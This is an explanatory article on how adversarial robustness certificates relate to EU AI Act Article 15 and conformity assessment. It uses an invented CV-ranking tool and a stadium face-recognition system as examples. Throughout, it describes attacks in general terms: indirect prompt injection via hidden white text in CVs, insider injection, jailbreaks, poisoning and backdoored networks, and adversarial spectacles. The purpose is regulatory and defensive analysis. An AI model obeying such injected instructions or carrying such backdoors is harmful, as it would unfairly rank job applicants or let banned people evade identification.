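# Adversarial robustness certificates in enterprise purchasing and EU AI Act conformity assessment

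## Attacks, high-risk systems and certificates: the basic terms

An adversarial robustness certificate is a statement, based on a proof, test or audit, of how well an AI system withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail. Companies encounter these certificates when they ask AI sellers for evidence of security, and also in European law. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires all AI systems it classes as high-risk to be resilient against attack. Whoever puts such a system on the market must first show, through a procedure called conformity assessment, that it meets the Act's requirements.

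Security researchers, purchasing departments and lawyers use many of the same words, sometimes with different meanings. "Certificate" is the most confusing, because it can mean either a proof about how a model treats some test images or an official assessor's document about a whole product.

Two invented products illustrate the terms. The first is a tool that ranks job applicants. A software company builds it on a large language model rented from another firm and sells it to employers, who enter CVs and a job description and receive scores and a shortlist. The second is a face-identification system for stadiums. Cameras record the crowd, and after an incident staff compare faces from the footage with a database of known offenders.

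### Attacks and threat models

The European Commission's *Article 15*, the online text of the Act's rule on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, lists four kinds of attack. One is data poisoning, the manipulation of a model's training data. Suppose the software company tunes its ranking tool on past applications, and a dishonest contractor labels every CV that mentions a certain obscure course as a good hire. The tool will then favour anyone who lists that course.

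In model poisoning, a ready-made component used to build the product has been tampered with. For example, the maker of the stadium system might download a face-recognition network and train it further, unaware that the network's publisher has built in a back door that prevents the system from matching anyone who wears a badge with a particular pattern.

In an attack using adversarial examples, the attacker alters the input rather than the model. For example, a banned supporter could wear glasses with a computed pattern on the frames so that the face system mistakes him for someone else. Confidentiality attacks aim to extract information. An applicant might manipulate the ranking tool into outputting its hidden scoring instructions, or an outsider might query the face system repeatedly to work out whose photographs its makers trained it on. The Act also lists "model flaws", which are weaknesses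 that attackers can exploit rather than a type of attack.

That list omits prompt injection, which is probably the most obvious danger for any system built on a language model. Prompt injection means placing instructions in the model's input, or in data the model reads, to divert it from its intended use. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft cybersecurity standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, distinguishes direct and indirect forms. The injection is direct if the ranking tool asks applicants written questions and one of them types an instruction to the model instead of an answer. It is indirect if an applicant hides white text on the white background of a CV, telling the model to rank that candidate first, and an unsuspecting recruiter uploads the file. The indirect form is harder to police because the person operating the system has done nothing wrong and may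 never see the text.

The CEN and CENELEC draft defines some attacks slightly differently from the Act. In the Act, an adversarial example is any input designed to make the model err. The draft limits the term to inputs with a "small perturbation", meaning a slight change from what the system would normally receive, so patterned spectacles may not count. Its broader term, "model evasion", covers attacks that alter a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A seller who promises protection against "adversarial examples" may therefore be promising less than the Act's phrase covers. The draft also extends data poisoning to material that a system looks up while running, such as documents in a company's search index, whereas the Act refers only to the training data. The draft dates from May 2026, and its wording can still change.

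Any claim about resistance to these attacks depends on a threat model, which is a set of stated assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and number of attempts. A reasonable threat model for the ranking tool might assume an attacker who wants a place among the top five candidates. She knows that a language model reads the CVs but has not seen its instructions. She can reach the tool only through the upload form, and she gets one try per vacancy.

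Changing one assumption about the attacker can change the result a good deal. If a hidden instruction works 2 per cent of the time, fifty applications give a chance of 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent, that at least one succeeds, provided each is an independent try. For the stadium system, the result is most sensitive to the assumption about access. A visitor cannot edit the camera's pixels and has to work with his face, clothing and accessories, but if he can get hold of the same face-recognition network, he can practise on it as often as he likes. His goal matters too, because avoiding a match and passing for a specific other person are different tasks, and a buyer can learn little about one from a test of the other.

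### Providers, deployers and model suppliers

A company's responsibility for making an AI system withstand attacks depends on its legal role. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority, other than for personal purposes. The software company is the provider of the ranking tool, and each employer that buys it is a deployer. In the other example, the vendor is the provider and the stadium operator is the deployer.

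The firm that rents out the language model has a third role, as the supplier of a general-purpose AI model. The Act uses this term for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into their own products. The software company, rather than the model's supplier, is the provider of the ranking tool, and the Act calls a company in that position a downstream provider. The software company is therefore responsible for the resilience of a product whose central part it did not train and perhaps cannot inspect.

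Article 25(4) of the Act, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Under the same amendments, a breach of this duty can lead to administrative fines.

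A buyer can also become a provider unintentionally. According to the law firm Freshfields, deployers take on provider obligations if they change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A personnel department would do this if it bought a general office assistant and used it to rank job applicants. The original provider must then hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, where the new provider needs these to comply. The original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Sellers of general assistants have good reason to include such a clause in their terms, so a buyer planning this kind of change should check for it first.

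### Two ways of becoming high-risk

According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification starts from the intended purpose the provider specifies. The provider's sales material helps determine that purpose, along with the instructions for use and the technical documentation, so a brochure can affect whether a system is classified as high-risk.

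One way an AI system can qualify as high-risk is through product law. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two conditions, both of which must be met. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or be such a product itself, and those laws must require a third-party conformity assessment of the product. AI in robot-assisted surgery is a typical example. The 2026 amendments narrowed this route, so that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or to property. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or quality control is excluded. A component whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, regardless of what its maker calls it.

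The other route to high-risk status is a list of uses in Annex III, in areas such as education, employment, credit and biometrics. Both running examples qualify this way.

The ranking tool falls under employment. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked cases from its draft guidelines, describes a nearly identical product and classes it as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision, even though recruiters can override the ranking. Software that only sorts the information in CVs into a searchable database is exempt, and a tool that helps a candidate polish her own CV is outside the category. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm because, for instance, it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares an assessment. The exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on one must document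 its reasoning before the system goes on the market, and must register the system.

Whether a facial recognition system is high-risk depends on whether it identifies people remotely. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page classes comparing stadium footage with a database after an incident as high-risk, because visitors take no active part in the identification. A camera at the entrance that checks each visitor against a list of banned people is not high-risk, because people step in front of it to get in. Unlocking a phone is not high-risk for a similar reason. The same network could run both the footage search and the entrance camera, and the same patterned spectacles might fool both, but only the footage search would fall under the high-risk rules. The Commission's *AI Act* page lists real-time remote identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces among the banned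 practices.

These worked cases carry limited authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The two examples here seem unlikely to be classified differently, since both are fairly typical of their categories.

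### When the duties start

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Union moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The ranking tool and the stadium system both fall under the December 2027 date.

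The Act will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A system's status depends on when the first unit of its type and model went on the market, and later units share that status. So if the software company lawfully sells its first copy in October 2027, it may keep selling the unchanged tool to new customers in 2029 without any conformity assessment. A buyer in that year could find two competing ranking tools, both legal, only one of which has been through the assessment.

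It remains unclear how much change is too much. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the trigger as a system being "substantially modified", but the amended article refers to significant changes in design, and the Act defines "substantial modification" separately and for another purpose. This matters for software companies whose products run on rented language models, because they have to move to a new version when the language-model firm retires the old one. Neither the article nor its explanatory recital settles whether that move alone is a significant design change.

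Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. This deadline would apply to a version of the face system made for the police.

### Four documents called a certificate

In the research literature, a certificate is a mathematical proof, exact or statistical, that a model's output does not change within a defined set of input changes. In symbols, for a model f, an input x and a set S of permitted changes, f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ in S. For the face system, S might contain every way of making each pixel of an image slightly lighter or darker. The proof covers every attack that stays inside S, including attacks nobody has thought of, but it does not cover spectacles if S does not include them. It also does not show that the original answer was right, so a certificate can be issued for an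 image in which the model mistakes one man for another.

A test report records what happened when testers attacked the system. If they submit 300 CVs with hidden instructions and 9 reach the shortlist, the attack success rate is 3 per cent. Unlike a proof about the model, this figure describes the whole product, but only under the attacks the testers tried.

Most sellers use "certificate" to mean a voluntary one. A certification body checks a product, or a company's management system, against a published standard or scheme and issues a document if it passes. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures by which a company runs its work, so a certificate for one covers the company rather than its products. The software firm could hold such a certificate in good faith and still sell a ranking tool that can be manipulated with white text on a white background.

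The Act has its own certificate, which only a notified body can issue. A notified body is an independent assessor that a member state has designated, and its certificate concerns the legal requirements for high-risk systems, including resilience to attack. The CE marking is the provider's own indication of conformity, according to the European Commission's text of the definitions, though buyers sometimes mistake it for a notified body's certificate.

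Who did the checking also matters. In a first-party assessment, the seller examines its own product, as when the software company's engineers attack the ranking tool before release. In a second-party assessment, the buyer examines it, as when an employer hires its own specialists to attack the tool before signing the contract. In a third-party assessment, a body independent of both examines it. These labels describe the assessor's position, not the quality of the work. A seller's own engineers, with full access to the model, may find more than an outside laboratory that has only a week and a user login. A mathematical proof can come from any of the three, and anyone with the model and enough computing power can check it.

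The Act defines "conformity assessment" as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements. The definition does not mention a third party, although a "conformity assessment body" is one by definition. For some high-risk systems the provider's own assessment is enough, so a seller can truthfully say that its product has passed conformity assessment even if nobody outside the company has examined it.

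## What Article 15 requires

Article 15 sets rules on accuracy, ordinary malfunctions and attacks. None of its five paragraphs contains a test method, a pass mark or the word "certificate".

### The five paragraphs

Article 15(1), in the European Commission's online text, requires providers to design high-risk systems that reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and that perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The Act does not define "lifecycle" or "consistently". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) suggests reading consistency as low variance, meaning that a metric such as robustness stays close to its average over time, with the acceptable variance depending on context. If the ranking tool blocks 97 per cent of hidden instructions in March and 70 per cent in April,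 after a change of language model, it would probably fail the consistency requirement on any reading.

Article 15(2) requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. This duty is weak because the Commission need not publish a benchmark, and providers need not use one that somebody else publishes. The paragraph names accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, so it covers benchmarks for resistance to attack only through the catch-all phrase "any other relevant performance metrics".

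Under Article 15(3), the instructions for use must declare the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics behind them.

Article 15(4), on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. *Recital 75* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when something abnormal happens. The stadium system might refuse to propose a match when the footage is too dark.

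The same paragraph requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. A ranking tool that retrained itself on hiring decisions would face this problem, because employers mostly hire people the tool has already ranked highly. Nolte and colleagues argue that Article 15(1) still applies to systems with fixed models, whose outputs can reduce their accuracy by changing how people behave, for example when applicants learn to write the kind of CV the tool ranks highly.

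Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, requires systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. For AI-specific vulnerabilities, the provider's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. These measures go beyond prevention. For example, a provider that cannot stop every instruction hidden in a CV can still flag CVs whose extracted text differs from the visible text, and then correct the ranking.

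### Accidents and attacks

The last two paragraphs of Article 15 separate failures by cause. As Nolte and colleagues read them, robustness covers unintentional causes and cybersecurity covers deliberate ones. Adversarial examples therefore fall under cybersecurity, and Article 15(5) lists them by name. The Act's recitals, which are explanatory and non-binding, support this classification. Recital 76 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes adversarial attacks among cyberattacks, and Recital 77 (AI Act Service Desk) treats them as a cybersecurity risk.

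Machine-learning researchers, unlike the Act, usually treat both resistance to attack and resistance to natural changes, such as fog or a new camera, as kinds of robustness. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) follows this usage and discusses adversarial attacks as part of the Act's robustness requirement. The drafting history explains some of the confusion. The 2019 expert guidelines on which the Act builds put resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety", and the Commission moved it to cybersecurity only in its first draft of the Act. Recital 27 still has the older arrangement, which Nolte and colleagues regard as a leftover.

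A seller's "robustness certificate" may therefore be evidence of compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity paragraph but not with its robustness paragraph. For example, a face recognition system that resists all the glasses patterned to fool it in a test could still fail in heavy rain.

The AI Act also uses a narrower idea of cybersecurity than the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, whose definition of a cyber threat includes accidents as well as attacks. Nolte and colleagues see a conflict here, because the AI Act gives some legal effect to certificates issued under the older law.

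### Three cases near the line

The applicant's attempt to alter the ranking by hiding white text in her CV almost certainly falls under the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15(5). She is a third party, since she neither makes nor runs the tool, and she exploits a real vulnerability in the language model. It is less clear that she is "unauthorised", because the provider's lawyer might argue that the employer gave her permission by inviting her to send a CV. But that was an invitation to apply for a job, and nobody gave her permission to alter the ranking. If permission to submit data were enough, Article 15(5) would miss many adversarial examples, because attackers often deliver them through ordinary inputs. The article does not mention prompt injection, but its list of attacks is not exhaustive.

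It is harder to decide whether a recruiter with a valid login is an unauthorised third party. Suppose he uses the job-description field to instruct the tool to favour a friend. He has permission to use the tool, and as an employee of the deployer he is a third party only from the provider's point of view. Recital 76 complicates the question by referring to "malicious" third parties, where the article uses "unauthorised". The recruiter is malicious but arguably authorised, while an uninvited security researcher who probes the stadium system to report its weaknesses is unauthorised but not malicious. Only the articles are binding, so the article's word should prevail, although Nolte and colleagues note that the EU's Court of Justice has given recitals great weight.

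The same paper places jailbreaks under cybersecurity. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a language model to bypass its safety limits, and they are often written by ordinary users with accounts. By that logic, permission to use a tool does not include permission to subvert it, and the recruiter's trick falls under Article 15(5). No court has ruled on this, because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. Until one does, it is safer for a provider to include insiders in its threat model.

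If the recruiter instead exploits no weakness but uses the tool for something its instructions rule out, such as choosing tenants, Article 26(1) makes the deployer responsible for measures that keep use within the instructions. The provider must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse in its risk management under Article 9.

Some failures involve no attacker. For example, a security engineer's CV might list a talk whose title is a well-known injection phrase, and the model might obey the phrase and rank her first. This is an error under Article 15(4) because nobody tried to manipulate the system, although an attacker could have used the same words. The same applies when a supporter's ordinary scarf happens to confuse the face recognition system. A provider may be unable to tell from its logs whether an incident falls under Article 15(4) or 15(5), and a defence against one kind will often work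 against the other. The distinction still has legal consequences if the two paragraphs set different standards.

### How much resilience is enough

Nolte and colleagues think the standards for accidents and attacks differ slightly. They treat Article 15(1) as a general principle that Article 15(4) makes specific, so that the "appropriate" level for accidents is the highest possible one. Against attackers, a system only has to be "resilient", through technical solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. They suggest the standards differ because a provider has more control over its own errors than over attackers who adapt to each new defence.

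The wording could also support the opposite order, because "as resilient as possible" makes an exception for what is impossible and "resilient" alone does not. But the word "appropriate" in the next sentence of Article 15(5) again allows some leeway. The practical difference is probably small, because the same limits apply to both paragraphs. Article 8(1) ties all the requirements to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9(4) lets the provider balance measures that serve different requirements, and Article 9(5) allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable.

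Recital 74, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the state of the art. A hidden instruction that works once in fifty attempts may be tolerable in a tool that suggests training courses but not in one that decides who gets an interview. The duty also becomes stricter as better defences become generally accepted, without any amendment to the Act.

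It is less clear what happens when the state of the art is poor. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a European Commission Joint Research Centre report on the original proposal, concluded that the duty applies to the AI system as a whole and not directly to its components. A provider with a weak model can therefore comply by reducing the risk elsewhere in the system. The maker of the ranking tool might turn each CV into an image and extract only the visible text. That would remove white-on-white instructions but leave the model as susceptible to injected instructions as before.

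The report also warned that compliance may not be feasible for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies. If so, a provider cannot justify selling an unsafe system by arguing that nobody knows how to secure one. Nolte and colleagues place more emphasis on technical limits, reading "appropriate" as an acknowledgement that complex models cannot resist every attack. The two positions are compatible, since a system can contain a vulnerable model and still carry an acceptable overall risk. But they would lead a cautious provider and a confident one to different decisions about the same product.

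The narrower phrase "where appropriate" lets a provider omit a measure that does not fit the system. If the stadium vendor trained its network from scratch, it has no pre-trained component and little reason to guard against a poisoned one. Nolte and colleagues infer that the provider must at least examine each component before deciding whether to omit a measure, and then derive the system's overall performance from the individual results.

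Those results are difficult to combine. Suppose a filter catches 90 per cent of hidden instructions and the model, tested alone, ignores 90 per cent of them. If the two defences fail independently, 1 per cent of attacks succeed, but if the model obeys every instruction the filter misses, 10 per cent do. Only a test of the complete system can distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to prefer the Joint Research Centre's emphasis on the whole.

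The list of AI attacks in Article 15(5) covers only vulnerabilities specific to AI. Nolte and colleagues propose identifying these by asking whether the weakness would disappear if a non-AI model replaced the AI model. A hidden instruction would not affect a simple rule that awards points for qualifications, so that weakness is specific to AI. Hidden keywords naming qualifications the applicant lacks would fool the simple rule too, so they fall outside the list. The provider must still deal with them, because the opening sentence of Article 15(5) covers all kinds of system vulnerabilities.

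### What providers must measure and record

Tamponi and colleagues object that Article 15 sets objectives without parameters, metrics or thresholds of acceptability. The article does omit these, but other provisions require the provider to choose its own. Under Article 9(8), the provider must test every high-risk system before it goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose.

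Setting the threshold before testing prevents the maker from running the test and then calling any result acceptable. The maker of the ranking tool might write down that hidden instructions may lift a weak candidate into the top five in at most 2 per cent of attempts. If testing shows 5 per cent, it has to improve the tool or justify a new threshold in its records. However, it could have chosen 10 per cent at the start, limited only by the requirement that the threshold be appropriate, as judged by whoever later reviews the file.

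The choice of metric leaves as much discretion as the choice of threshold. Researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between normal and manipulated inputs, and Nolte and colleagues note that a model can look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another. Suppose the footage contains 1,000 faces, 10 of them belonging to banned supporters. The system finds 8 of the 10 and raises no false alarms, so it is right about 998 faces, or 99.8 per cent. If all 10 then put on patterned spectacles and the system finds none of them, it is still right about 990 faces, or 99.0 per cent. A report could truthfully state that the attack reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, although the share of banned supporters found fell from 80 per cent to zero.

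Providers must give buyers some of this information in the instructions for use. Article 15(3) requires only accuracy levels there, but Article 13(3)(b) also covers robustness and cybersecurity. The instructions must state the levels that the provider has tested and that deployers can expect, along with known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. Recital 74 adds that providers should communicate performance clearly and without misleading statements. A phrase such as "protected against adversarial attacks" states no level, so it seems unlikely to satisfy Article 13.

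The fuller evidence belongs in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires this file to describe the cybersecurity measures and robustness metrics, and to include test logs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider keeps the file for the authorities and, where the procedure involves one, for a notified body. Deployers have no general right to see it. An employer buying the ranking tool is entitled to know its stated level of resilience, but has to negotiate for the reports behind it.

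### Criticism of the wording, and the case for it

Some of the criticisms by Nolte and colleagues concern drafting. The term "model flaws" in Article 15(5) has no established meaning in machine learning. In software, a flaw is usually a coding error, but the attacks listed beside the term exploit models that work as designed. Nolte and colleagues interpret it to mean exploitable weaknesses, which seems to be the only reading that fits the paragraph.

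Unlike other EU rules on security, Article 15(5) mentions only technical measures, although Article 15(4) requires organisational ones. The omission is strange because staff who can recognise a manipulated CV are an obvious defence. The deployer's duties under Article 26(1) partly make up for it. *prEN 18282*, the draft cybersecurity standard from CEN/CLC/JTC 21, covers both organisational and technical solutions, so the gap may matter little in practice.

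Tamponi and colleagues go further in *Lost in Vagueness*. They argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, and that a statement about it means little unless it specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which disturbances. Both depend on the use case, the data and the type of model.

Two published studies tested neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers subjected a network that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides to six kinds of adversarial attack at three strengths each. In the other, researchers trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both teams measured how far the network's ability to separate positive from negative cases fell. The first test bears on Article 15(5) and the second on Article 15(4), and a good result in one would not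 predict a good result in the other.

Tamponi and colleagues conclude that general standards will not be enough. They propose keeping a common layer of principles and terms and adding standards for particular domains, which would list the relevant disturbances and point to suitable tests. A repository of recommended methods, open to suggestions from providers, would keep the guidance up to date. The proposal sensibly describes what providers need, but it would require many more documents from standards bodies that are already late with the general ones. Companies would also have some incentive to recommend tests that their own products pass.

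There is a good case for keeping numerical thresholds out of the Act itself. Article 15 applies to exam grading, border control and surgical robots alike, and no single limit on attack success rate could suit them all. *Lost in Vagueness* notes that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, while the Act took more than three years to pass. With a fixed threshold, sellers would also train their systems to pass the official test, and attackers would try something that was not in it. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects the Act's approach with the "reasonably practicable" standard in safety regulation and argues for controls proportionate to the severity and uncertainty of the risk. Under such a standard, a provider cannot stop at a legal minimum when a better defence is available at reasonable cost.

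This argument is convincing for the text of the regulation, and Tamponi and colleagues do not really dispute it. They mainly criticize the standards that are supposed to supply the detail. Until those standards exist, the provider chooses the metric, the threshold and the attacks to test, and then reports that it has met its own target.

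## When an outside body must assess the system

For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider sets the robustness target and is the only party that checks, before sale, whether the system meets it. Article 43 of the Act determines when an outside body must also check, based on the type of system and sometimes on which technical standards the provider has applied, but not on how easy the system is to attack.

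### The steps of Article 43

The first step is to find out whether product law covers the system. If the system falls under a law listed in Section A of Annex I, such as those on medical devices, toys or lifts, the provider follows that law's assessment procedure. The European Union's July 2026 amendments make clear that this holds even if Annex III also lists the system's use. Article 43 does not apply to products under Section B of Annex I, such as vehicles.

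For all other high-risk systems, the assessment procedure depends on which of the eight points of Annex III applies. Points 2 to 8 cover areas such as education, employment and critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems in these areas assess the systems themselves, without a notified body, under a procedure called internal control.

Biometrics, in point 1, is the only area of Annex III where a notified body can be compulsory. A provider can choose whether to involve one if it has applied harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. It has the same choice if it has applied common specifications, which the Commission can adopt when standards fail to appear. A notified body becomes compulsory if neither exists, if the provider has applied a standard only in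 part, or if it has not applied existing common specifications. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the body's involvement is compulsory only for the restricted part.

| Type of high-risk system | Route | Is an outside assessor compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Product under Annex I, Section A, whether or not Annex III also lists the use | Procedure in the product law, extended to the Act's requirements | Depends on the product law. Where that law lets manufacturers who apply harmonised standards assess alone, the standards must also cover all the Act's requirements |
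| Product under Annex I, Section B (vehicles, civil aviation and, since July 2026, machinery) | Product law only | Depends on the product law |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), standards or common specifications fully applied | Internal control or notified body, as the provider prefers | No |
| Annex III, point 1, standards and specifications missing or not fully applied | Notified body, under Annex VII | Yes |
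| Annex III, points 2 to 8 | Internal control, under Annex VI | No |

The ranking tool falls under employment, so the software company assesses it alone. It would do so even if there were no harmonised standard on cybersecurity, whereas the stadium vendor would then have to use a notified body. The software company cannot choose that stricter route to reassure buyers, because Article 43(2) makes internal control mandatory. It can hire a certification body, but the certificate would be voluntary and not issued under the Act.

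The stadium system is biometric, so its vendor needs a notified body while the harmonised standards are late. The vendor would probably still need a notified body if only the cybersecurity standard were missing, since no harmonised standard would cover that part of what it must prove. Once it can apply a complete set of standards, it may assess the system itself. If it makes a version for the police, it cannot choose its own assessor under Annex VII. The market surveillance authority, which also checks systems already on sale, acts as the notified body for systems meant for law enforcement, immigration and asylum authorities or EU institutions.

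This division is a rather odd guide to security. The ranking tool takes in text from strangers who have an obvious reason to manipulate the tool, yet nobody outside the company has to examine it. The Act requires outside assessment only for systems whose use it considers especially sensitive or that already need it under product law, so a buyer worried about attacks should not read the absence of a notified body as a sign of low risk.

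### What the provider checks alone

Annex VI sets out internal control, which the compliance vendor Standard Intelligence divides into three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act, assesses the technical documentation against Articles 8 to 15, and confirms that design, development and post-market monitoring match that documentation. For the ranking tool, the second check would include comparing the hidden-instruction test results with the threshold the company wrote down beforehand.

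Under the amended AI Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must draw up an EU declaration of conformity and keep it available to the authorities for ten years. By drawing it up, the provider takes responsibility for compliance. The provider must also affix the CE marking and, for most Annex III systems, register the system in an EU database.

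Where a notified body is responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the CE marking. The number must also appear in any promotional material that mentions that the system meets the requirements for the marking. A stadium operator buying a remote identification system can check for this number. If the CE marking has no number, the vendor assessed the system alone, which is lawful only if the vendor fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, so the operator can ask which ones it applied.

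### What a notified body may do

The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes a two-part assessment of the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation. The provider applies for both parts and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. A notified body that refuses a certificate must inform the others, so the provider cannot easily hide a failure by applying to another.

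In the first part, the notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17. With a good system, the stadium vendor's staff would know, for example, who reviews newly published attacks and who can stop a release. If the vendor later wants to change those procedures, it must tell the notified body, which decides whether the changed procedures are still adequate.

The second part concerns the product. The body examines the technical documentation, including the provider's test reports, and can obtain full access to the training, validation and testing data where the task requires it. It may demand more evidence or further tests from the provider. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".

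This makes the assessor the first outsider to review the stadium vendor's choice of metric. If the vendor reports only that patterned spectacles reduced overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, the assessor could ask what share of banned supporters the system still finds. But Annex VII prescribes no attacks, number of attempts or pass mark, so much depends on how sceptical the assessor is. According to the German testing and certification organisation VDE, the draft standard prEN 18285 is meant to make such assessments more consistent by setting out their phases and the types of evidence required.

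The notified body may inspect the trained model and its parameters (the numbers the model learned in training) only if it needs them to assess conformity and has exhausted every other reasonable means. It must give reasons for the request, and trade secret and intellectual property law still applies.

This order is a sensible way to protect the vendor's property, but it can put the assessor at a disadvantage to an attacker. If the vendor built its system on a public face-recognition network, a banned supporter can download that network and practise attacks on it. The assessor can download it too, but it has to judge the version that the vendor trained further, which it can't download. A body that wants to test against a well-informed attacker therefore has a good argument that ordinary queries are insufficient, but it has to make that argument before it gets access.

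If the system passes, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The certificate names the provider, identifies the system, gives the conclusions of the examination and lists any conditions for validity. The certificate and its annexes must contain the information needed to evaluate conformity, so they should be more useful to a buyer than a one-page certificate. If the notified body refuses to issue a certificate, it must give detailed reasons. If the training data fail the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

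### Expiry and later changes

Article 44 limits a notified body's certificate to four years for Annex III systems and five years for AI in regulated products. A certificate issued for the stadium system in January 2028 would therefore expire by January 2032. The body can extend a certificate after a reassessment, each time by up to the same limit.

Attack methods can change a lot in four years, but the notified body can act before the certificate expires. It carries out periodic audits of the quality management system, may enter the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems, and may run additional tests on a certified system during an audit. If it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. Annex VII does not fix the interval between audits or require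 new attack tests at each one. The certificate's issue date is therefore a poor guide to when anyone last tested the system against attacks, and a buyer would need the audit reports to find out.

Self-assessment under Annex VI has no expiry date. The software company must keep its declaration of conformity up to date, but it does not have to repeat the whole procedure after four years if the ranking tool has not substantially changed.

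A substantial modification requires a new assessment under either route. Article 43(4) applies this rule whether the provider plans to distribute the modified system further or the current deployer continues to use it. Recital 128 includes any change that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, and any change of intended purpose. Changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

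Replacing the language model in the ranking tool seems at least as far-reaching as changing its operating system. If the new model blocks far fewer hidden instructions, as in the earlier example, the change clearly affects compliance. The exception is unlikely to apply, because the recital describes learning as automatic adaptation, and a company that swaps models makes the change itself. But since the tool falls under internal control, the software company decides whether the modification is substantial and, if so, performs the new assessment. Only a market surveillance authority that investigates later is likely to question its judgement.

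The stadium vendor has less freedom to change its system if it went through Annex VII. It must inform the notified body of any intended change that could affect compliance. The body then decides whether to require a new assessment or to examine the change and issue a supplement to the certificate.

This control could delay a security fix. Suppose researchers publish a new spectacle pattern that fools the system, and the vendor retrains the network to resist it. Retraining could affect accuracy for everybody else, so the notified body has good reason to review the change. But Annex VII sets no deadline for the body's decision and has no fast track for urgent repairs. A vendor would do well to agree on a timetable with its notified body in advance, and a buyer could ask whether it has.

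### AI in regulated products

For products under Section A of Annex I, whether an outside body must assess the system depends on laws that mostly don't mention AI. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) mapped every procedure in those laws to the products that can use it. They work at Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessors, but the article gives their own views.

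EU product law builds most of its procedures from eight modules, lettered A to H. In module A the manufacturer controls everything itself. In module B an outside body examines the product's type. Module C must be combined with B and requires the manufacturer to ensure that its production matches that type. Module G covers the verification of individual units. Module H, full quality assurance, involves a check of the manufacturer's quality system, and its variant H1 adds an examination of the design.

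The mapping found that every module is used by at least one law in Section A, and that these laws often allow a choice of several modules for the same product. Annex VII of the AI Act closely resembles module H1, which is otherwise available only under the laws on lifts and cableways. Most other products reach the market through procedures that differ fundamentally from the Act's procedure for AI. For instance, modules B, C, F and G do not require an audit of the quality management system.

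Jacobs and colleagues consider this a serious gap. A single inspection reveals little about a system that keeps learning or whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, so an assessor also needs to know how the company handles unexpected behaviour and whether it follows its own procedures over time. The same reasoning applies to attacks. A medical image classifier may withstand every attack known when it is examined but fail against one published a month later. Its safety then depends on whether the manufacturer notices and responds.

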